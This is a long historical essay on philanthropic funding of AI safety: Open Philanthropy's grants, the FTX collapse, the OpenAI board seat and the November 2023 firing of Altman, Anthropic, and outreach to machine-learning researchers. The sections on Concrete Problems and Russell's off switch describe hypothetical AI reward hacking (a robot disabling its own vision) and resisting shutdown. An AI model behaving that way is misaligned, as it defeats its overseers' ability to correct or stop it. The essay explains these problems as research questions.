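Open Philanthropy probably gave between half and three-quarters of all philanthropic money for AI safety. The share is uncertain because other donors' giving is harder to count. Those donors include Musk, who gave $10 million, Tallinn, the many small donors to groups such as MIRI, and a large fund that appeared in 2022. If they gave between $100 million and $250 million altogether, which is a guess, Open Philanthropy's $330 million was between 57% and 77% of the total. Excluding its $102 million for CSET,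 much of whose work is on ordinary security policy, lowers the range to 48–70%. These estimates leave out what AI companies spent on their own safety teams.

The FTX Future Fund launched in 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Within months it had committed about $160 million across all its causes, including AI safety, and groups in that field began to plan around a second major donor. On November 10, 2022, the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The bankruptcy estate later tried to recover some of the money that recipients already had, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

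The collapse left organisations with unfunded budgets and made the field depend even more on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. Open Philanthropy could not simply replace the money, so it paused most new commitments in the area while it worked out how much it could cover.

A field can come to share its dominant donor's opinions without being ordered to. In 2018, an organisation that wanted to warn the public about AI would have had to raise most of its money from donors other than Open Philanthropy, whose leader feared such publicity. Grants also work as endorsements. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the OpenAI grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that it served more as an endorsement of OpenAI than as funding.

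Open Philanthropy was one of few funders of AI risk work, though not by choice. In 2015 Karnofsky had worried that Musk's gift would leave nothing for him to do, but two years later Dewey reported that hardly any other funders had entered the field, even though AI was getting more attention. If Open Philanthropy had given less, the field would have had less money, at least in the short run. Karnofsky also preferred to support good leaders with few or no conditions and let them choose their projects. This gave grantees some freedom, though most would need another grant in a few years.

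### Friends and the echo chamber

Karnofsky raised the possibility that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community were an "echo chamber", reinforcing one another's views. In his post on hits-based giving, he wrote that he shared a house with people who had similar interests, and that some staff had even deeper social connections in the fields they funded.

He argued against a rule excluding friends. If a few grants do most of the good, such a rule might eliminate the best one by shutting out the people whose judgement he most trusted. Instead, he proposed that staff tell whoever made the decision about their connections, look for the best counterarguments, and consult colleagues who had no such ties.

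But a group funding its friends' bad ideas could offer the same defence. Karnofsky's change of mind shows how this might happen. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) says that he came to respect effective altruists more partly because they had noticed AI risk early. In his longer account, he says that this growing respect also made him more inclined to trust their arguments about AI. Because each belief supported the other, together they were weaker evidence than two independent reasons would have been.

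There is also evidence that Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking extended beyond a closed circle. An expert panel chose the winners of the 2015 grant competition that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, and Karnofsky said he would not have taken part if his non-technical staff had been choosing them. Some of the largest academic grants went to established professors who had made their reputations elsewhere, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio. By 2017 Dewey found it easier than he had expected to agree with AI researchers on useful projects, although the prospect of funding may have helped.

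Open Philanthropy disclosed less about its grants as they grew. In September 2016 it stopped publishing detailed explanations of most grants by default, according to its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*. In August 2017 it stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with the organisations it funded. Staff were still supposed to disclose those relationships internally, but readers could no longer see which grants they affected.

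## Open Philanthropy's OpenAI grant and board seat, 2017–2023

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky joined the lab's board of directors. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who also advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, later the president of Anthropic. Five months later, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing its staff's personal ties to grantees.

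### Paying for a partnership

OpenAI first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support for the whole lab, with Karnofsky and one other director jointly overseeing its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the money alone to do some good, but the case for the grant depended on the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He would argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research, and help connect OpenAI with groups such as Bostrom's institute.

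Open Philanthropy was looking for companies or independent labs that openly aimed to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. A third company, Vicarious, published too little for Open Philanthropy to be sure whether it fitted. DeepMind already belonged to Google, so OpenAI was the obvious place to seek a board seat.

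Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation devoted purely to reducing risk. If progress shifted from universities to industry, safety researchers would need to work where the best systems were. Open Philanthropy also thought a leading lab could make safety a respectable career and would have a say in policy once transformative AI seemed close.

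Open Philanthropy also doubted that anyone could plan well more than ten years ahead. A research project helps only if its assumptions prove right, but a relationship with an important lab might be useful in many situations. And OpenAI had other donors, so unlike several small safety groups, it would not depend on one funder.

When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreements with OpenAI, though it expected some to appear later.

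This reasoning had two weaknesses. Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the advice of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI, though it also consulted safety organisations and other labs. More seriously, its published case does not discuss whether the money or the endorsement might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy may have weighed that danger privately, in line with Karnofsky's own advice on worst cases. OpenAI's staff reviewed the published case before it came out, which gave Open Philanthropy little incentive to dwell on the danger there.

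### From Karnofsky to Toner

The lab soon needed far more money than a philanthropist was offering. According to OpenAI, Musk stepped down as co-chair in February 2018 and told the remaining leaders that December to raise billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it". In March 2019 the leaders created a company inside the non-profit that could take investors' money but capped their returns.

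Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer, 33 times Open Philanthropy's entire grant. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, summarises the account of the deal in Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, which draws on more than 300 interviews. Bill Gates was unimpressed by AI that played games and by a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. He wanted a research assistant that could read books and answer questions about them. OpenAI's closest product was the language model GPT-2, so its researchers set out to train a larger one, partly to win him over. After the deal, some members of Amodei's team thought Microsoft had received more access to the technology than Altman had told them it would.

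Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. Karnofsky had by then married Daniela, so he was on OpenAI's board while his wife was a founder of a new competitor. He left the board in 2021, citing the potential conflict of interest.

On September 8, OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner was joining its board. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was now director of strategy at CSET, Open Philanthropy's largest policy grantee. Karnofsky had invited her to replace him, according to the encyclopedia article *Helen Toner*. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have had a lasting right to the seat, and depended on the other directors being willing to elect someone it found acceptable.

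Toner joined a board of nine. Three outside directors left during 2023 and were not replaced, which left three staff members (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three outsiders (Toner; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora). The outsiders could now remove Altman if either Brockman or Sutskever joined them, whereas four votes would have been a minority on the board of nine.

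### Five days in November

On paper, the board was very powerful. The non-profit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, even at investors' expense. They could dismiss the chief executive and choose their own successors. They could also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, at which point the licence held by Microsoft, which had no board seat, would no longer cover OpenAI's newest technology.

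In the autumn of 2023 Toner co-wrote a CSET paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had delayed its chatbot to avoid adding to the excitement about AI. Altman complained to her and she apologised, but the board was already divided.

On November 17 Sutskever told Altman by video call that the board was firing him. The public announcement gave only one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors also removed Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She began trying to bring Altman back, so they replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. In texts that Fortune reported from the 2026 trial, Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

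Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (*OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026). Murati was the first to sign the staff letter, although she had earlier reported problems with Altman's management to the board. Sutskever also signed it, three days after telling Altman he was fired. Toner later testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own choice would decide it.

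Late on November 21 the directors agreed to take Altman back. Fortune (2023) named the new board as Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the three who had voted to dismiss Altman. Toner and McCauley left, and Open Philanthropy lost the seat it had obtained in 2017. At the trial, according to California Insider, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included the old board's departure and a new board approved by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Altman answered that he had come back at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people.

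The directors kept their legal authority, but they could not make engineers stay, and OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers. Many employees also stood to lose a lot of money, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could still have refused to give in, and Toner reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But most of the staff would have carried on at Microsoft, under a board with no duty to humanity, so their threat to leave put the most pressure on directors who took the mission seriously.

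### Why the directors lost confidence

When she resigned, Toner (2023) denied that the board had been trying to slow AI down, as many people had assumed, and wrote that the issue was "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". The following spring, she told a podcast that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, but that after years of this the four directors concluded they could not believe what he told them (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

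Witnesses at the trial gave more examples. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for roughly a year before the vote (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

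Altman denied trying to deceive anyone and spoke of misunderstandings. The accusations surfaced in a competitor's lawsuit, and Toner and Sutskever had an interest in defending their own decision. Murati's testimony is harder to discount because she had helped bring him back. In March 2024, a law firm hired by OpenAI to review the events found that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal, not concern about safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary.

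The board failed even though it was enforcing honesty, a standard that nobody at OpenAI opposed in principle. Directors who tried to delay a profitable product on safety grounds would probably have had even less support. The board might have done better if it had explained itself, since it gave staff almost nothing to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted to bring Altman back.

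During those five days there was also talk of merging OpenAI and Anthropic. Sutskever said in a deposition that Anthropic had at first been excited about the idea, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The deal would probably have put Amodei in charge, but according to the Marketing AI Institute it quickly ran into practical obstacles. Sutskever said Toner had suggested the merger, which she disputed. If it had gone ahead and the staff had stayed, it would have brought the safety network much closer to running the industry's leading company than any board seat had.

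### The funder's own test

In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that it would later ask whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading labs, and how far the two agreed about risk. It planned informal reviews every year and a more thorough one after three years. No such review has appeared in public.

OpenAI did several things that Karnofsky had hoped for. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages because of worries about misuse. It also had an active alignment team, which Christiano led until 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called.

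But each of these has another plausible explanation. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI when Karnofsky arrived, and wanted alignment research anyway. Sutskever had predicted in January 2016 that the lab would become less open. Karnofsky may have helped with the charter or stopped worse decisions that outsiders haven't heard of, since directors' discussions are confidential. Public evidence shows that OpenAI took safety more seriously than most companies in those years, but it doesn't link any particular decision to the board seat.

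A later commitment was similarly hard to value. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. Some of the grant's supporters took this as proof that the grant had been worthwhile. But if OpenAI's computing power quadrupled each year, that fifth would be less than 0.1% of the total after four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

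Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance. The lab released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and KTVU's *Live updates* on the 2026 trial put the company's value at $852 billion. Few people were predicting anything like that in 2017. OpenAI's importance also raised the stakes of the grant, because influence over such a company is more valuable and helping it move faster does more damage.

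The partners came to disagree. By early 2021 Amodei had left to start a competitor, and in 2023 Karnofsky's successor on the board voted to dismiss the chief executive. But the break was never complete. In 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. The foundation welcomed him as someone prepared to challenge its assumptions.

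### Whether the grant did harm

Soon after the announcement, Hoffman had argued that Open Philanthropy was giving up more for the board seat than the small sum suggested, because the grant served more as an endorsement than as funding. It came to 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised, so he doubted that OpenAI was after the money. A commenter replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Hoffman was more worried that donors deciding where to put their resources the following year would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and take that as an endorsement.

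Hoffman's 3% figure is misleading because most of the promised billion dollars never arrived. In March 2024 OpenAI said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the total was about $135 million, Open Philanthropy supplied 22% of it. OpenAI may therefore have needed the money, which weakens Hoffman's argument about price. But he had also argued that a large contribution would mean Open Philanthropy was expanding an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous.

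Defenders of the grant point out that OpenAI was over a year old by then and in no danger of closing. Without the $30 million, it would probably have asked its original backers for more money or set up its for-profit company sooner. In that case, Open Philanthropy's money gave OpenAI a little longer without investors to satisfy, and may have slowed it down.

Critics reply that breakthroughs depend partly on how many attempts a lab can afford. If every $1 million of research had a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract a giant investor, a lab with $105 million would have a 65% chance of at least one such result, and a lab with $135 million would have a 74% chance. The 1% figure is invented, and the difference disappears if somebody else would have supplied the missing $30 million. Both sides are guessing about what other donors would have done.

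OpenAI's safety-minded researchers may have mattered more than the grant money. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers then train the model to give the kind those people prefer. He saw the method as a step toward alignment, but it also helped turn a clumsy text predictor into ChatGPT. Neither man joined because of the grant, but if it reassured other safety-minded researchers that OpenAI was a good place to work, it could have advanced both safety and capabilities far more than $30 million of spending would.

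Before the crisis, Karnofsky defended the decision in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else being equal. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought it had set some good precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. He judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall effect, because much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

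If OpenAI would have existed anyway, how it compares with a hypothetical alternative cannot count for or against the grant. The board seat has to be judged by what Karnofsky achieved in the boardroom, and the public has little evidence of that beyond assurances that he spoke up for safety. The claim that the grant caused great harm is also unproven. The critics' best-documented complaint is the loss of the seat. By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy's network had no vote in the company whose importance it had foreseen.

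### Anthropic as the second bet

Anthropic's founders wanted people who feared AI to run a frontier lab themselves, so that they would not have to persuade a chief executive. Their first backers included Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment round in May 2021, and Moskovitz, who took part in it. In April 2022 Bankman-Fried led a second round of $580 million. His companies supplied about $500 million of it, roughly 70% of everything Anthropic had raised by then.

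Ordinary investors would probably have funded a team with this record eventually. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested in the first round. Sympathetic investors may have mattered more for the terms, since they let the founders grow the company without giving much control to people who wanted quick profits. But a sympathetic investor's shares can later be sold to anyone who can pay for them. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold Bankman-Fried's stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and the largest buyer was a company linked to an Abu Dhabi state fund.

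In a July 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky reminded listeners that he was married to Anthropic's president, then made the case for such a lab. He said a successful and careful company could spend its income on safety research with the most advanced models. It could also train experts, devise tests for dangerous abilities and support regulation. Later, if it were the first to have very powerful AI, it might use that AI to make the next systems safe, whereas a less careful company would use it to build them faster or to sell products.

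He was just as direct about the dangers, saying that a lab determined to win gives everyone less time and uses talent and money that could have gone to something better. He did not want listeners to conclude that they should start an AI company, and said his remarks were "not a ringing endorsement".

Wiblin raised a problem that applies to both bets. Some safety-minded people wanted OpenAI to lead, while others preferred DeepMind or Anthropic. If each joined their favourite, they would speed up all three labs without giving the safest an advantage. Karnofsky replied that their opinions are probably somewhat better than chance. If 60% of these people joined one lab, 30% another and 10% the third, the best one might still gain an advantage, and all three might be better than the companies that would otherwise lead.

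This addresses who leads, but not the worry about speed, because every recruit still makes some lab faster. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, adding a third team raises the probability of disaster from zero to 33% if no team knows its own or any other team's capability, enmity is total and the importance of skill is set at 2. But the model assumes that all teams choose their level of safety in the same way, while Anthropic's founders were betting that their team would choose differently.

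Anthropic's early conduct supports both views. It had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. The restraint was real, but it lasted only until OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. In a document it showed to investors in the spring of 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. That pitch relied on the same belief in a decisive lead that had started the worry about races.

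Karnofsky later went to work at Anthropic. *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview, discusses whether anyone can trust Anthropic or any other AI company. Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly two months before the crisis at OpenAI. The trustees hold no shares and gradually gain the power to elect most of the directors. By the end of 2023, Amazon and Google had together promised Anthropic up to $6 billion, and both supplied it with computing power. Directors chosen by the trustees could dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's board did, but they would also need the staff to stay and the suppliers to keep providing computing power.

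## Efforts to win over machine learning researchers, 2015–2022

Board seats and investments gave the safety network access to the leaders of a few companies. The people who would design and train advanced AI were a much larger group, and most of them worked in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data or experience.

Safety advocates wanted machine learning researchers on their side because researchers choose which problems to study, review one another's papers and train the next generation. Officials also ask researchers whether a danger is real, and a dismissive answer from a famous professor could undo years of lobbying.

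Researchers can also refuse to cooperate. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work for the US military. In 2019 Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. People don't always do what they say in a survey, but staff who felt as strongly about careless AI development would make it harder for their lab to be careless.

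### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In June 2016, a month after Karnofsky announced Open Philanthropy's bet on AI, his three technical advisers and three other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) for machine learning researchers. They restated much of the worry about advanced AI as research questions about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to imprecise speculation.

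They described five problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** people cannot check every decision, so the robot has to learn from occasional feedback that a stray phone is not rubbish.
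- **Safe exploration:** the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but should never try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. The designer might instead subtract points for any change to the room, measured as the distance between its present state and its original one. The robot would then lose points when people moved the chairs, so it would have a reason to stop them.

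A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because doing nothing then means dropping it. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for gaining too much influence over its surroundings, for instance by carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. But the best-known measure of influence depends on how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes hardly counts, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone.

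A doctoral student could start work on any of these problems without having an opinion about human extinction. But they were also smaller versions of the problems Bostrom and Yudkowsky had raised. If a superintelligent system ruined the world while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, the ruin would be an enormous side effect, and the paper's discussion of side effects mentions research on machines that do not resist being switched off.

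The 2016 paper became a standard reference. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of its five problems with real cases and finds that the list leaves out important parts of what went wrong. The list sorts accidents by where the technical design failed, which suited its audience but gave less attention to the organisations that use the systems.

### Stuart Russell and the off switch

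Russell could make a bolder case than most because he had co-written the standard AI textbook, and nobody could credibly say he didn't understand the field. In 2014 he argued that an advanced system would give people exactly what they asked for, which might not be what they wanted. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* names him and Bostrom among the few established academics who brought alignment to mainstream researchers.

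In 2016 Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with money from Open Philanthropy. Its central idea was that machines should start out unsure of what people want and learn it from their behaviour, rather than be given fixed goals.

Russell and three Berkeley colleagues showed in 2017 how this uncertainty could make a machine accept being switched off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the robot waits, an owner who knows which case applies will permit the good action and switch the robot off before the bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 points on average, so the robot does best by waiting and not disabling its off switch.

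The result depends on its assumptions. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, and a robot whose owner often makes mistakes may do better to ignore the owner. But the calculation turned a frightening scenario into a problem with a definite answer, which other researchers could extend or challenge.

### Fellowships, workshops and contests

Professors had applied for safety money through the 2015 grants programme. Students were more promising, since they had not yet committed to a subject, but they depended on supervisors who might disapprove. In 2018 Open Philanthropy began funding doctoral students in machine learning directly, with seven in the first year. Researchers also organised safety workshops at the main machine learning conferences, where students could present safety work to an ordinary academic audience and list it on their CVs.

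In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, directed by Dan Hendrycks, ran a competition for short arguments about the risks of AI. Hendrycks recalled in the online discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* that contests had failed to produce the writing he wanted. He began writing a long overview of catastrophic risks himself, drawing partly on entries from the first round.

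He had already moved much of his time from technical work to outreach that year, partly because he had noticed well-connected guests becoming much more anxious about AI at a rich person's party before ChatGPT came out.

### Ninety-seven interviews

Some safety researchers preferred private conversation. One wrote in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* that a major reason for joining an industry lab was the chance to advise people who made important decisions. The researcher thought this had gone fairly well but admitted that outsiders would see little evidence of it.

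In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2022), Vael Gates tried to find out what such conversations achieve. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. All but five came from lists of people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, then discussed with each researcher whether the arguments were valid.

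Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of these, 51% (about 42 people) said the hour-long interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about 12) said it had led them to do something new at work. Even if everyone who did not answer would have said no, the share reporting a lasting effect would still be 43% of all 97 researchers.

It is less clear what the effect was. Gates asked only whether the interview had had a lasting effect, so someone who had become more sceptical could truthfully say yes. The researchers were also replying to the person who had interviewed them, which may have encouraged polite answers. And Gates had no control group of similar researchers who talked about something else for an hour, so we cannot tell how many would have said the same about any interesting conversation.

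Few of the researchers Gates interviewed were recruited to work on alignment. Gates asked 55 of them about doing so, and 13 (24%) were potentially interested. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. None of the researchers who later reported a new action at work had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Those who were interested mostly wanted a specific problem close to their existing work.

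Researchers at higher-ranked universities were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments, with a correlation of 0.37. That was encouraging for a strategy aimed at leading experts, but Gates tested many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some will have appeared by chance.

Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Germany who later became chief executive of the safety organisation Apollo Research, had a different impression of senior people. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with other doctoral students and some only brief chats beside a poster. The few professors and postdoctoral researchers he met were the most dismissive. He suggested that their status depended on their current field and that they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI collapse.

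Hobbhahn found people more open than he had expected, but they took him less seriously if he began with extinction. He had more success starting with technical questions, such as how to look inside a neural network to see how it reaches its answers, and the conversation often turned to extinction after half an hour anyway. He recommended sending people *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because academics ignored blog posts but would read a paper.

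Even researchers who agreed with Hobbhahn rarely changed what they worked on. Many wanted to know how to contribute, but often hoped to describe their existing research so that it sounded more like AI safety. Hobbhahn thought this was reasonable for students who needed publications. He stopped trying to convert people and instead tried to explain the problem well, because even researchers who never work on safety may review papers or grant applications about it.

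His report is one persuader's account of his own conversations, and it doesn't include how many people agreed. But he had no obvious reason to invent the disappointing parts, and they fit Gates's findings.

### What researchers liked to read

Gates and Collin Burns also tested reading material on 28 researchers chosen at random from the authors at three machine learning conferences. The researchers rated each item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

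The highest-ranked material was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt on how AI systems change in kind as they grow. Long essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, both of Open Philanthropy, ranked last, although many effective altruists admired them. In their comments, participants asked for experimental evidence and for work by AI researchers, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

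Only 28 people took part, so small differences in the ratings mean little. One of the items was also a talk by Gates. A more basic problem is that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction. Online commenters pointed out that an article on another subject might have won. The pilot measured what researchers enjoyed and agreed with, and people agree most readily with claims they already accept.

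The results also led to an argument about honesty. One commenter was frightened by the idea of choosing arguments for how convincing they are, because this works equally well for false conclusions. Another replied that it is not dishonest to start with the claims a listener finds most plausible and leave time to think, and that he would be happy for a sceptic to treat him the same way.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether reading changes minds by surveying 111 people with experience of machine learning and randomly giving each one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four passages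 had similar effects.

Field's experiment has the best design of these studies, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. A simple comparison of two groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of about one point on the five-point scale, which is a lot to expect from a few minutes' reading. The experiment is therefore evidence against large effects from a short text, but weak evidence about small effects or the effect of an hour with a well-informed person.

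Field also found that people who knew less about safety research were less worried. Only 21% of the sample knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

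Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity, in which case explaining the subject could reduce it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so their worry could explain their familiarity. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, who were far better informed and far more worried than the rest, and their inclusion alone could account for much of the correlation.

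### Support for safety rose, but fear of extinction did not

Large surveys can show whether opinion moved across the whole field, though not who moved it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared three surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which had asked authors at leading conferences many of the same questions:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
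|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI better than people at every task has extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that its long-run effects are extremely good | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of researchers who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which such AI has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

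Support for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the margin of error on the change is about 9 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

The timing suggests that researchers did not come to favour safety work mainly because they thought advanced AI was closer. By the time the 2022 survey closed in August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, their forecasts of human-level AI had moved by only one year, while support for safety research had risen sharply. Over the next year, their forecasts became 13 years earlier, but support rose by only two points.

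Zhang and colleagues place the change even earlier. They surveyed authors at NeurIPS and ICML in September and October 2019, and 524 of the 3,030 they contacted answered at least part of it. Sixty-eight percent wanted AI safety to have more priority, compared with the 47% they report for the 2016 survey. If the two surveys are comparable, almost all of the increase came within about three years of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the opening of Russell's centre.

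The surveys may not be comparable. Zhang and colleagues defined safety broadly to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, and they warned that this might explain part of the difference. Interest in safety might also have grown because self-driving cars were appearing on public roads, or because newcomers to a fast-growing field thought differently from established researchers. The surveys are consistent with successful outreach, but they cannot separate its effect from these other causes.

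Researchers had come to think that safety work deserved more support, which was all that *Concrete Problems* had asked of them, but they had not become more afraid of extinction. The median chance they gave of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three AI Impacts surveys, and a separate analysis of the 2019 respondents put it at 2%.

The medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found that 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it no chance. By 2023 the first figure had fallen to 38%, although respondents now expected human-level AI much sooner.

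Researchers' opinions of Russell's argument were similarly mixed. In 2023, after reading a summary of it, 54% of those surveyed said the problem it describes was very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought the problem was harder than others in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. Researchers had rated the problem lower on both importance and urgency in 2016.

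Zhang and colleagues found that in 2019, researchers attached significantly less importance than the American public did to keeping AI aligned with human values. The safety network may therefore have spent most of its effort before 2023 on the more sceptical audience.

### Disputes about the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, won one of the 2015 safety grants. AI Impacts later invited him to take part in its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective of people who expect AI to destroy humanity. His case shows that a researcher could accept the technical programme while rejecting the worry that had inspired it.

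Katja Grace defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left because of the questions about extinction. People who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is strong evidence that activists did not produce the result by answering in large numbers. It does not resolve Dietterich's complaint, because a question's wording could influence an indifferent researcher as much as a worried one.

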